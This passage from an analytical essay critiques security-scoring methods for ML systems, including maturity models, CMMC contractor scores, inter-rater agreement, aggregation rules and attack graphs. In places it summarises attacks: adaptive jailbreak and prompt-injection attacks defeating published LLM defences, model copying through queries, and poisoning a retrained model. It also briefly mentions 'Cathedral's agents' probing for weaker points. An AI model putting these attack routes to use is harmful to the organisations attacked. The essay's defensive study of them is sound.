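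Breier and colleagues describe three levels for each of their 31 factors. For backups, the lowest level means no procedures, the middle means procedures for critical systems, and the highest means formal procedures for all systems. The levels are only a guideline, and an assessor may give any score from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't attach numbers to the levels, so assessors have to assume that they stand for 0, 0.5 and 1, and decide for themselves what separates a 0.6 from a 0.7.

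Huang and colleagues rate each control as 0, 1, 2 or 3. For limits on how often someone can query a model, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer, and 3 a limit that adapts to circumstances. A control with no evidence in the files they specify scores 0. This rule makes ratings easy to check, but it underrates an organisation that protects itself well and keeps the proof somewhere else.

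Maturity models rate how firmly a practice is established in an organisation. *MLSMM* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2023) proposes one for machine learning, with 19 practices and three levels. For example, an organisation at Level 1 hardens its models against attack ad hoc, one at Level 2 does so as standard practice for every model, and one at Level 3 builds hardening into training.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Security Maturity Model, released in May 2026, has five levels: Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient. It applies them to 12 categories, such as governance and incident response. Level 1 is the starting point, so there is nothing to measure. Each higher level has one to three indicators per category, and meeting an indicator suggests only that the organisation is probably at or near that level.

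The same control can receive very different ratings depending on the framework. Suppose the bank runs three different fraud models on each transaction and accepts the majority answer. This earns the top level for computational redundancy in the 2020 framework, but only Level 1 in MLSMM. Level 2 requires the organisation to add or remove models in response to specific threats, and Level 3 requires it to keep shuffling them so that attackers learn less. Neither rating measures how much harder the control makes it to get a fraudulent payment through.

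### From levels to numbers

All these levels form ordinal scales. They have an order, but the distances between them, which a weighted sum requires, are unknown.

The fourth asset in the worked example is the model that anyone could query without limit. Spacing Huang and colleagues' levels evenly would turn them into 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. A fixed query limit would then score 0.33, and total coverage for proactive confidentiality would be 0.72. But copying a model can take thousands of queries, so even a crude limit might stop most attempts. If the assessor gave it 0.8 for that reason, which would still be consistent with the order of the levels, total coverage would be 0.92.

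Huang and colleagues recognise the problem, so they treat sums of their levels as a rough summary and rely mainly on the number of attack techniques at each level. The Cloud Security Alliance calls its levels qualitative and says they do not amount to a precise score. Someone who wanted a number could convert Level 3 to 0.6, by dividing by five, or to 0.5, because it is two of the four steps from Level 1 to Level 5.

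Maturity levels also have a different purpose from implementation scores. The Alliance advises organisations not to aim for Level 5 in every category, because the last step is expensive and often reduces risk very little. It suggests Level 3 or 4 in most categories for many large organisations, and Level 2 or 3 as a starting point for smaller ones. MLSMM also lets each organisation choose its own target. But in a weighted sum, anything below 1 counts as a shortfall. A small firm that deliberately stayed at Level 3 everywhere would report 0.5, and its board might then pay for improvements that the Alliance considers poor value.

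Scoring the firm against its own target would fix this, but a manager could then raise the score by lowering the target. It seems better to report the level and the target side by side, without combining them.

### A middle level that hides a gap

Three of the 2020 factors (data flow, data storage and model storage) have a middle level that doesn't work with the formulas. This level, called "Secure", means that controls protect confidentiality and integrity but an attacker could still affect availability.

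The formulas use one implementation score for all three attributes. A data store at this level is rated 0.5, so it gets half marks for both confidentiality and availability, even though it protects the first and not the second.

In the worked example, total coverage with the half-finished data store was 0.32 for proactive confidentiality and 0.90 for proactive availability. If "half finished" meant this middle level, a fairer assessor would rate the store 1 for confidentiality and 0 for availability, which would change coverage to 0.63 and 0.80. Scoring each attribute separately would solve the problem and add only six numbers to the assessment for these three factors.

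### Present, correct, effective and followed

The older checklist that Breier and colleagues recommend for evaluating controls, which Lynette Barnard and Rossouw von Solms published in 2000, has four parts. For the bank's backups, they might look like this:

- **Functionality.** The bank has a backup system, and it runs.
- **Correctness.** The copies finish without errors, and the fraud detector's files open.
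- **Effectiveness.** The bank can restore the detector within the time that its security policy allows.
- **Operation.** Staff follow the procedure, for instance by keeping one copy disconnected from the network.

An inspector can establish the first three by technical means. The fourth depends on people, and it can change without anyone touching the system.

Breier and colleagues define implementation quality broadly, so an assessor should find out whether a factor is in place and whether people follow the procedures that make it effective. The printed levels are narrower than this definition. By my count, the top level for 21 of the 31 factors depends on having a procedure, process, policy or assigned responsibilities. The bank could get full marks for backups without ever having restored one, and no level of any factor requires anyone to have tested the control against an attack.

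Requiring evidence helps, but evidence that a control exists is the easiest kind to produce. Huang and colleagues made their own copy of KServe, an open-source system for running models, and added an automatic scan for security flaws in its code. Committing the scan's configuration file raised the rating for vulnerability scanning from 0 to 3, the maximum. The file is good evidence that the scan is set up to run, but much weaker evidence that the scanner finds the flaws that matter or that anybody fixes them.

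One safeguard would be to cap the score of any untested control at 0.5. If nobody had tested the load balancer in the worked example, its score would drop from 1 to 0.5, and total coverage for proactive availability from 0.90 to 0.50. The cap is arbitrary and the penalty is harsh, but the organisation could probably remove the penalty in an afternoon by testing the load balancer with more traffic than one machine can handle.

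### Model robustness

Robustness is much harder to test than a load balancer. At the middle level of the 2020 framework, an organisation trains its security-critical models to resist a predefined set of attacks, which an assessor can check from training records. At the top level, it trains all its models to resist "potential adversarial attacks". Nobody can verify that, because potential attacks include those not yet invented.

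An assessor could attack the model and measure the damage. In *Foe for Fraud*, altered transactions reduced recall to 0.56. If the bank retrained its own detector on transactions altered in the same way, the same attack might lower recall only to 0.85. But an attacker who made ten small changes, checking the model's response after each, might still reduce it to 0.30. (The figures for the bank are invented.) An implementation score of 0.9 for "model robustness" would be accurate for the first attack but badly wrong for the second.

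Published defences regularly turn out to be weaker than their original evaluations suggested. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent language model defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Most of the original evaluations had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

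MLSMM avoids the measurement problem by rating the practice instead of the result, so it can reward a practice that doesn't work. Jedrzejewski and colleagues give two examples of activities that earn Level 1 for hardening: adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs, and distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already published attacks in 2017 that defeated distillation as a defence. A company that carefully applied distillation to every model could reach Level 2 with almost no improvement in security.

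A robustness rating is of little use unless it is reported with the attack used, the attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts, the model version and the test date. The result is at best an upper limit on how well the model would resist an attacker with the same access, since a more skilful one might do better. It also goes out of date quickly. A bank that retrains its detector every month is no longer using the model it tested last month.

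### Two assessors and thirty ratings

Assessors may read the same evidence differently. Huang and colleagues tested this by having a second assessor rate 15 controls in each of two open-source projects, KServe and vLLM. Both assessors used the same frozen copies of the projects and the same list of permitted files.

The raters gave the same rating in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and were within one level of each other in 29 (96.7%).

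Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, especially as both assessors gave a lot of zeros. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

1. The first assessor gave a 0 in 13 of the 30 cases and the second in 12. If their ratings were unrelated, both would give a 0 in 13/30 × 12/30 = 17% of cases.
2. The same calculation gives 5% for a rating of 1, 9% for a 2 and 0.2% for a 3. Agreement by luck therefore comes to about 32%.
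3. Actual agreement was 60%, which is 28 points better than luck. Perfect agreement would have been 68 points better.
4. Kappa is 28 ÷ 68 = 0.41.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With only 30 ratings, the estimate is rough, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.67.

Huang and colleagues also report weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. It comes to 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the weighting penalises larger gaps. Partial credit seems reasonable if the ratings go into a weighted sum, where a small difference does less harm than a large one. But it assumes specific distances between levels, and an ordinal scale doesn't define those distances.

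The assessors disagreed in these 12 cases, with the first assessor's rating given first.

| Control | KServe | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanning | 0, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Checksums for released models | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Incident response | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Access control | 2, 1 | agreed |
| Query limits | 1, 0 | agreed |
| Abuse detection | 0, 1 | agreed |
| Channel for reporting flaws | 2, 3 | agreed |
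| Asset inventory | 0, 1 | agreed |
| Threat modelling | agreed | 0, 1 |

Assessors disagreed mostly about controls that a project's documents described but no other file confirmed. If the documentation mentions security scans but no file shows them running, one assessor may give credit for the intention and another may not.

In seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't, so they disagreed about whether the control was there at all. Describing the ratings as "within one level" therefore makes them sound closer than they were. Huang and colleagues expect such differences to have only local effects on their results. That may be optimistic, since their rules treat a missing core defence as the worst case.

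In nine of the 18 agreements, both assessors found no evidence of the control. In the other 21 cases, at least one assessor found some evidence, and the two agreed only nine times.

Adding up the ratings hides much of this disagreement. Each assessor's ratings for vLLM add up to 12 out of a possible 45, so both would report 0.27, although they disagreed about four of the 15 controls and would have given the project's developers different lists of things to fix. For KServe, the first assessor's total is 16 (0.36) and the second's is 19 (0.42).

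If the assessors still disagreed after re-examining the evidence, the rule was to keep the lower rating. But the ratings in the paper's main results all match the first assessor's, including for five controls that the second assessor had rated lower. The assessors may have settled every disagreement in the first assessor's favour when they looked at the evidence again.

An assessment under the 2020 framework would probably produce less agreement. These assessors chose from four levels, looked in specified files and rated only the 15 controls, out of 62, that leave traces in a public code repository. An assessor using the 2020 framework can choose any number from 0 to 1 and has no list of acceptable evidence.

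### The US defence contractor score

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a much larger official example, and money depends on its ratings. It requires American defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information to score themselves against 110 security requirements from NIST.

The requirements cover ordinary measures for keeping information confidential, such as access control, encryption and physical security. The score is not specific to machine learning, so a contractor could get a perfect score with a model that is easy to fool.

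Under the federal regulation *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, published in the eCFR, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it does not meet. An applicable requirement counts as met only if evidence supports every part of it, and drafts do not count as evidence. A requirement that doesn't apply also counts as met.

| Points lost | Number of requirements | Likely effect of a gap | Total |
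|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | Serious break-in or loss of data | 220 |
| 3 | 14 | Specific and confined | 42 |
| 1 | 51 | Limited or indirect | 51 |

The deductions add up to 313, so the lowest possible score is 110 − 313 = −203. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, has no point value, but the assessor cannot complete the assessment without an up-to-date one.

Only two requirements allow partial credit. A contractor loses five points if nobody has to use multi-factor authentication, which means proving identity in two or more ways, but three if only remote and privileged users do. It also loses five points for having no encryption, but three if it uses an encryption product that hasn't passed the government's validation. Every other requirement is scored as either met or not met. This leaves less room for optimism than a scale from 0 to 1, but a contractor that has finished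 95% of one of these requirements loses as many points as one that hasn't started.

The range makes scores easy to misread. A contractor with a score of 51 has kept 254 of the 313 points at stake, or 81%, even though 51 is slightly less than half of the maximum score of 110.

### When 88 passes and 105 fails

The pass mark is 80% of the maximum, or 88 points, under section 170.21 of the same regulation. A contractor with 88 or more but less than 110 can get a conditional pass if it closes the remaining gaps within 180 days.

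A contractor can defer only minor gaps worth one point and the three-point gap for unvalidated encryption. But it may not defer the security plan or five of the one-point requirements, including escorting visitors and keeping records of who enters the building.

Scores alone can therefore rank a contractor that fails above one that passes. A contractor that misses 22 deferrable one-point requirements scores 88 and passes conditionally, while one that misses only vulnerability scanning, which is worth five points, scores 105 and fails.

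The rule works like the thresholds in the 2020 framework but is more practical because it sets a deadline for fixing the gaps it allows.

### 104 or −142

For years the government relied mainly on contractors to report their own scores. The Aerospace Corporation's *Supplier Performance Risk System* (2021) explains that contracting officers had to verify that a bidder had an assessment on record. This confirmed that a score existed but did little to show whether it was right.

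In January 2021, MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was actually −142. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the two scores are 0.98 and 0.19. The company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

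MORSECORP admitted these facts and settled for $4.6 million, of which $851,000 went to the whistleblower who brought the case. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2025) notes that nothing in the settlement indicates that anyone stole or exposed protected information. The government alleged that the company had claimed payment while knowing it did not meet its contracts' security requirements. Besides the false score, the failings it admitted included going three years without a proper written security plan.

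The consultant found that MORSECORP had implemented only 22% of the controls, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*. When the company finally updated its score, it reported 57, then 82 in October 2023 and 110 in May 2024, all based on outside assessments. The company went from −142 to full marks in less than two years, so an honest score in 2021 might have led to better protection much earlier.

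Other contractors have faced similar allegations. Alston & Bird describe one case in which the government accused the Georgia Institute of Technology of submitting false scores, and another in which Penn State University paid $1.25 million over claims that it had not adequately protected defence data.

### How often contractors score themselves too highly

Court cases can't show how common the problem is, because they involve contractors that someone reported. Good audit figures are hard to find. HCRS, a company offering to help contractors comply, repeats another firm's claim that audits found errors in 75% of cases where contractors said they met every requirement. This figure deserves little weight because it is second-hand and appears in a sales announcement, and an error could mean one missing requirement or 80.

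Contractors have become less sure of their scores even as the scores have risen. In a 2026 survey commissioned by CyberSheath, a compliance company, the average self-reported score was 51, up from 33 in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026). Before 2025 the average had never been above zero. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) reports that 65% of contractors were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024.

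This could mean that contractors have started to inflate their scores, or that they have learned enough about the requirements to doubt their earlier answers. The survey doesn't show which. Either way, the average contractor would be well short of the 88 points it needs to pass, even by its own assessment.

MeriTalk reports that 63% of surveyed contractors that had been through a third-party assessment said they passed first time. Almost all the contractors assessed had used an outside firm to help them prepare, so presumably most of the other 37% had expected to pass too.

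### The 2026 suspension

The government had planned to rely less on self-assessment. From 10 November 2026, contractors handling the sensitive information would have needed a third-party assessment. Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) reports that the Pentagon suspended that change on 13 July and set up a task force to review the programme. The Pentagon was worried about the cost, particularly to small businesses.

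During the suspension, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and some assessments by government staff. The Cyber AB, which accredits the outside assessors and so has an interest in the outcome, objects strongly. In its response to the review, it argues that self-assessment has already failed in the defence industry. The MORSECORP case supports that view, but one case can't show whether third-party assessments would be worth their cost to thousands of honest small firms. Government checks on a random sample of self-assessments would be cheaper and would produce the missing figures on how often contractors get their scores wrong.

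The Pentagon asked contractors whether they carry out self-assessments only for compliance, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) adds that it also asked which of the controls reduce risk meaningfully. This suggests that the Pentagon probably lacks good evidence for its deductions of 5, 3 and 1.

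More than 1,100 responses arrived, and over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants the programme to depend less on assessments at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for reform by late October.

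## Combining the ratings: averages, weakest links and attack paths

The CMMC score and the 2020 framework both add up their ratings, so a high rating on one control makes up for a low rating on another. The total can therefore mislead even if every rating is accurate, because good backups don't stop a thief who has a stolen password.

### When adding is justified

Suppose that how much of one item a person would give up to get more of another does not depend on the levels of the remaining items. If this holds for three or more items, each item can be scored so that the sums rank all the options correctly. Decision theorists usually cite a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa for this condition.

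Those scores have to come from trade-offs between items, which are hard to work out. Most people instead rate each item separately, as an assessor does under the 2020 framework. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, explain that this shortcut needs a further condition called difference independence, which means that an improvement in one item must be worth the same whatever the levels of the others.

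One example is a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length and a figure for consumption. The trade-offs meet the textbook condition for an additive formula, but better health is worth more to someone with 50 years to live than to someone with five. Asked for the halfway point between a quality of 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally say 0.6, but the additive formula that ranks lives correctly uses 0.45. A sum built from the natural answers can therefore rank lives in the wrong order.

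The success rates of many security controls multiply in the same way. If the bank's monitoring detects a certain share of intrusions, and its response team contains a certain share of those detected, the share of all intrusions that are detected and contained is the product of the two.

| Monitoring | Response | Average | Intrusions contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 8% |
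| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 72% |

Better monitoring raises the average by 0.30 with either response team, but the bank contains an extra 6% of intrusions with the poor team and an extra 54% with the good one. The average can also rank banks in the wrong order. A bank with perfect monitoring and a response rating of 0.1 averages 0.55 and contains 10% of intrusions, while one with 0.5 for both averages 0.50 and contains 25%.

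Controls that can replace each other break the condition in the opposite direction. A second backup system is worth a lot if the first doesn't work and very little if it does, but a weighted sum adds the same amount for it in both cases.

Smith and Dyer suggest redefining the items when the condition fails. The bank could replace its two ratings with a single rating for the share of intrusions it contains, and estimate that share from exercises. This works well for two controls that obviously belong together, but it is less practical for 31 factors, many of which affect each other a little.

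Few people check the condition. Smith and Dyer describe a US Air Force study that added up 134 attributes to compare 43 ideas for future systems, with no explanation of its method beyond "standard decision analysis techniques". Smith, a professor of decision science, admits that he didn't appreciate the importance of difference independence until he argued about it with Dyer. Breier and colleagues don't discuss either condition.

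### Separate routes and successive barriers

How misleading an average is depends on how the controls are arranged. Three controls that stop an attack with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.63.

| Arrangement | Chance of stopping the attacker |
|---|---|
| Each control guards a separate route, and the attacker picks one at random | 0.63 |
| Each guards a separate route, and the attacker picks the weakest | 0.10 |
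| Each guards a separate route, and the attacker can try all three | 0.08 |
| The attacker has to pass all three | 0.991 |

Suppose three controls work with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. If each control guards a separate route, an attacker who can try every route fails only if all three work, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. If all three guard the same route, an attacker succeeds only if they all fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. Both calculations assume that the controls work or fail independently.

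The mean is therefore correct for an attacker who chooses a route blindly. A criminal who sends the same attack to thousands of companies is fairly close to this, because he hasn't looked for the weakest point in any of them. A criminal who has chosen the bank as a target will look for it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make this objection to methods borrowed from engineering. Terrorists can research different attacks before they choose one, whereas a storm's path doesn't depend on which bridge is weakest. Cathedral's agents seem to have searched for a weaker point in a similar way at Anthropic, if they did turn to outside software only after failing to break into the company's own.

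The arrangement of the controls also determines which one to improve. If each control guards a separate route and the attacker picks the weakest, raising the third control from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the chance of stopping the attack from 0.10 to 0.50, while improving either of the others has no effect. If the attacker has to pass all three, raising the third control to 0.5 cuts the chance of a break-in from 0.9% to 0.5%, but raising one of the strong controls from 0.9 to 0.99 would cut it to 0.09%.

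The figure of 0.991 is only right if the three controls fail independently, and real barriers often share a weakness. Suppose 5% of attackers have an administrator's password that switches off all three. The chance of a break-in is then 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.009) = 5.9%, more than six times the original 0.9%.

Accepting the majority answer of several models protects the bank only if the models make different mistakes. Bitton and colleagues catalogue some attacks that a criminal develops on a substitute model and then uses on the real one. A disguised transaction that carries over from one model to another could fool all three of the bank's models at once.

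### Arithmetic on levels

Even where it makes sense to add controls together, their ratings may not be numbers that can be meaningfully added. Suppose two controls are equally important. One firm has half finished both, and another has finished one and not started the other. The number assigned to "half finished" determines which firm scores higher.

| Number for "half" | Two half-finished controls | One finished, one absent |
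|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

All three numbers preserve the order of the levels, which is all an ordinal scale provides. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) relates this to the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of measurement scales. Adding and subtracting require an interval scale, such as temperature, on which equal steps mean equal differences. Multiplying and dividing require a ratio scale, such as weight.

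The 2020 framework multiplies base weights by mapping strengths, although both are ordinal. Replacing the levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 keeps their order but can change the relative weights substantially. For the proactive confidentiality of asset 1, the data store's product is still 2 × 2 = 4, but robust training's product rises from 4 × 5 = 20 to 8 × 16 = 128, so the data store's relative weight falls from 0.17 to 0.03. An assessor who thinks each level is twice as good as the one below should use the second set of numbers, and the framework doesn't rule this out.

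If one firm is at least as good as another on every control, and better on at least one, it scores higher whatever numbers are assigned to the levels. With equal weights and three levels, the choice of numbers can change which of two firms ranks higher only if one has both more finished controls and more absent ones than the other. Two controls allow six combinations of ratings, ignoring which control has which rating, and the ranking can change in only one of the 15 possible pairs of combinations. With 31 controls there are 528 combinations, and the ranking can change in 29% of the pairs.

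So the order holds for 71% of pairs if every result is equally common. Real firms are probably more alike than this assumes. Krisper notes that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which would put many ratings in the middle, where the choice of number has the most effect.

### Whether rough scores can still set priorities

The best-known criticism of arithmetic on levels concerns risk matrices. A risk matrix is a table that gives a rating, such as low, medium or high, to each combination of frequency level and severity level. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

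Krisper retells an example in which one pipe leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both leaks count as frequent, but the first has negligible severity and gets a medium rating, while the second gets a high one. Over a week, though, the first pipe loses 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

Matrices do worst when severe events are rare, as they often are. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and risk is frequency times severity. Suppose also that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 then has a frequency of 0.15 and a risk of 0.09, but the matrix rates it medium because its severity is high. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, yet the matrix rates it low. Every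 medium hazard in this example is a smaller risk than every low one, so a manager would prioritise them better by choosing at random.

In *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment*, Hubbard and Evans (2010) extended the criticism to all common scoring methods that rely on judgement, which would include posture scores.

The defence of rough scores is that they still separate big problems from small ones. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested a matrix on 12 infections that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, so the conditions were right for Cox's worst case. But every infection the matrix rated medium had a higher calculated risk than every one it rated low.

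Mistakes appeared only when the researchers added four artificial data points to fill a gap. The matrix then rated two of these points, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, as medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 stayed low. They concluded that the problem is genuine but limited in practice, and that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to make them.

That is modest support, because twelve infections is a small sample and the researchers used severity figures they had chosen themselves in both the matrix and the calculation, which makes agreement easier. The real risks also differed so much that the low category alone covered a thousandfold range, from 0.003 to 3.

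Big differences between posture scores probably mean something, while small ones probably don't. If the bank scores 0.9 for availability and 0.3 for confidentiality, it should look at confidentiality first, since few reasonable codings would reverse that order. If two departments score 0.54 and 0.57, the difference is too small to justify moving money from one to the other.

### A perfect score from a weak control

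In the worked example, the division in Equation 1 could give asset 2 a perfect availability score for a barely relevant control. The same happens to the confidentiality score of asset 4, the most valuable of the four assets. That score depends on the data store alone, with a mapping strength of 1 out of 5, and reaches 1.00 once the store is finished.

The table shows how finishing all three controls affects proactive confidentiality. "Protection on offer" is the sum of base weight times mapping strength, before the division.

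| | Asset 1 | Asset 2 | Asset 3 | Asset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of value | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Protection on offer | 24 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Protection score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Asset 1 has 12 times as much protection as asset 4 by the assessor's ratings, yet the scores are identical and total coverage is a perfect 1.00. A director would so have no reason to suspect that the organisation's most valuable asset is its least protected.

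One remedy is to divide by a fixed benchmark instead. A control with the top rating on both scales has a product of 5 × 5 = 25. Dividing by 25 gives the four assets scores of 0.96, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.08, and lowers total coverage from 1.00 to 0.36. The benchmark is arbitrary, since a valuable asset might need several such controls and a trivial one none. This method also multiplies levels, which Krisper objects to. A simpler fix is to print the protection on offer next to each score, so that readers can see that the fourth asset has only 2.

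The division makes a score of 1.00 mean that everything on the list is finished, which is useful to a manager tracking a work plan.

### Minimums instead of averages

Huang and colleagues avoid adding until the very end. They start with attack techniques from ATLAS, MITRE's public collection, which links each technique to defences against it. They then link each defence to controls rated from 0 to 3 and calculate its strength as follows:

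1. Take the lowest rating among the mandatory controls, those the defence can't do without.
2. Take the highest rating among the substitutes, any one of which would do.
3. The strength of the defence is the lower of these two results.

KServe, one of the assessed projects, scored 2 for access control, 1 for query limits and 0 for detecting abuse. Suppose, as an invented example, that a defence against model copying requires access control plus either query limits or abuse detection. The defence's strength is the lower of the access control score and the better of the other two scores, which gives 1. Raising access control to 3 would change nothing. Raising either query limits or abuse detection to 3 would increase the strength to 2, and access control would then limit it.

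Each attack technique gets a feasibility level from 0 to 3, where 3 is the easiest. Huang and colleagues divide the defences against it into core ones, which block the attack directly, and optional ones, such as monitoring. If the weakest core defence has a strength of 0, feasibility is 3. If its strength is 1, feasibility is 2, and if its strength is 2, feasibility is 1. Missing or weak optional defences can also keep feasibility at 2 or 1. Feasibility is 0 only when every core defence has a strength of 3 and every optional one has a strength of at least 2.

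Finding a minimum or maximum requires only an order, so replacing 0, 1, 2 and 3 with other increasing numbers would not change which control decides the result. But the method still compares levels across different controls. For example, a 2 means permissions that depend on a user's role when rating access control, and a separate limit for each customer when rating query limits. The rule treats these as equally good, but nobody has measured whether they are.

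Huang and colleagues also used software to search for errors in their rules, such as a case where improving a control makes an attack look easier. The software found none in 302 checks. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent, though they could still be wrong about how attackers behave.

The minimum has the opposite fault to the average. It is right when a missing defence opens a separate route, but too harsh when the attacker has to pass every barrier. For the three controls from earlier, it gives 0.1 even when they are arranged to stop 99.1% of attacks. Huang and colleagues try to address this by deciding in advance which controls are substitutes and which defences are core. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can see which techniques it affects.

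### Five projects under three rules

In their "hardening" test on five projects, Huang and colleagues set as many as eight controls to 3. The summary index multiplies feasibility by impact for each of 54 attack techniques and adds the results. They fixed impact at 2, and feasibility can be at most 3, so the worst possible index is 54 × 3 × 2 = 324.

| Project | Index before and after | Fall | Techniques at feasibility 3, before and after |
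|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198, 184 | 7% | 19, 19 |
| vLLM | 232, 210 | 9% | 25, 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298, 256 | 14% | 42, 38 |
| TorchServe | 268, 230 | 14% | 30, 25 |
| Cassava Example | 324, 266 | 18% | 54, 43 |

Hardening left the worst case unchanged in every project, and KServe and vLLM had as many techniques at feasibility 3 as before. Each project then had nine techniques at the lowest level, presumably the ones that depend mainly on the hardened controls.

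A plain average would have made the hardening look far more successful. Hardening raised KServe's total from 0.36 to 0.64 of the maximum, so a manager could report that the score had nearly doubled, although all 19 of the easiest attacks were as feasible as before.

Real improvements had even less effect. When Huang and colleagues added an automatic security scan and an inventory of software components to their own copies of KServe and vLLM, the feasibility of one technique in each project fell from 1 to 0. Nothing changed at the higher levels.

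Two other versions of the rule were also tested. The permissive version required only one of the controls linked to each defence, and the index fell by 10% to 23%. The strict version required every linked control, and all five projects scored 324 both before and after hardening.

Under a strict weakest-link rule, all five projects look equally bad, and setting eight controls to their top level makes no difference. That might be accurate for a determined attacker with plenty of time, but it is useless for deciding what to do next. The result also comes partly from the rule that a control with no evidence in the specified files scores 0.

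They suggest treating a rule as too strict to be informative if more than about 90% of techniques are at the highest level in most of a sample of projects. The original rule passes this test, since only Cassava Example exceeds that share. The test can show whether a rule distinguishes between projects, but not whether it puts them in the right order.

### Attack graphs

Huang and colleagues judge each technique separately, but attackers often have to succeed with one before the next becomes possible. An attack graph maps these steps. AND steps require several conditions at once. For example, to take over a server remotely, an attacker needs both a program with a suitable flaw and a network connection to it. At an OR step, any one of several ways in is enough.

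Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, an open-source program that builds attack graphs, to cover machine learning. They demonstrated it on a small made-up company with a public web server, a prediction service, a feature store and a training server that produces a new model every hour. The program found two paths an attacker could take to get a malicious input past the model.

- **Querying.** The attacker sends inputs to the prediction service, which anyone on the internet can reach, and adjusts them until one gets through.
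- **Poisoning.** The attacker takes over the web server, uses it to break into the feature store, alters the training data there and waits for the company to retrain the model.

Each vulnerability has a likelihood of 0.35, 0.61 or 0.71, depending on how hard it is to exploit or how well the attack performs. At an AND step, the program multiplies the likelihoods. Multiplying the result by the impact gives the risk.

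| Path | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Poisoning | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

Poisoning would do twice as much damage as querying, but the attacker must succeed three times in a row, so the risk is half as high. Bitton and colleagues conclude that the company should deal with the querying path first.

For an OR point, the program calculates the chance that at least one path works. Here that is 1 − (0.39 × 0.85) = 0.67. The graph can also show how controls depend on each other. Fixing the web server closes the poisoning path and lowers the total to 0.61. Fixing the feature store after that has no effect, because the attacker can no longer reach it. A weighted sum would give the company credit for both repairs. The graph may undervalue the second repair, though, since an attacker might find a way to the feature store that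 nobody has mapped.

The likelihoods bring back the problem of arithmetic on levels, because they are numbers attached to "low", "medium" and "high", taken from an older version of CVSS. Bitton and colleagues use the same three numbers for attacks on models, but are inconsistent about which number goes with which level. Their printed formula gives 0.35 to attacks that perform well and 0.71 to those that perform badly. Their worked example does the reverse, which makes more sense. With the printed formula, the risk of poisoning would be 0.203 and the risk of querying 0.201, so the company would start with the poisoning path instead.

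Krisper recommends estimating ranges instead of single figures and simulating many combinations of values. Suppose the company thinks the chance of a successful querying attack is between 0.3 and 0.8. The risk of that path is then between 0.10 and 0.26. If the ranges for the three poisoning steps are 0.5 to 0.9, 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.6, the risk of poisoning is between 0.01 and 0.29. The two risk ranges overlap heavily, which a single figure for each path would not show, so the company should be cautious about saying which path is worse.

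### Keeping a graph up to date

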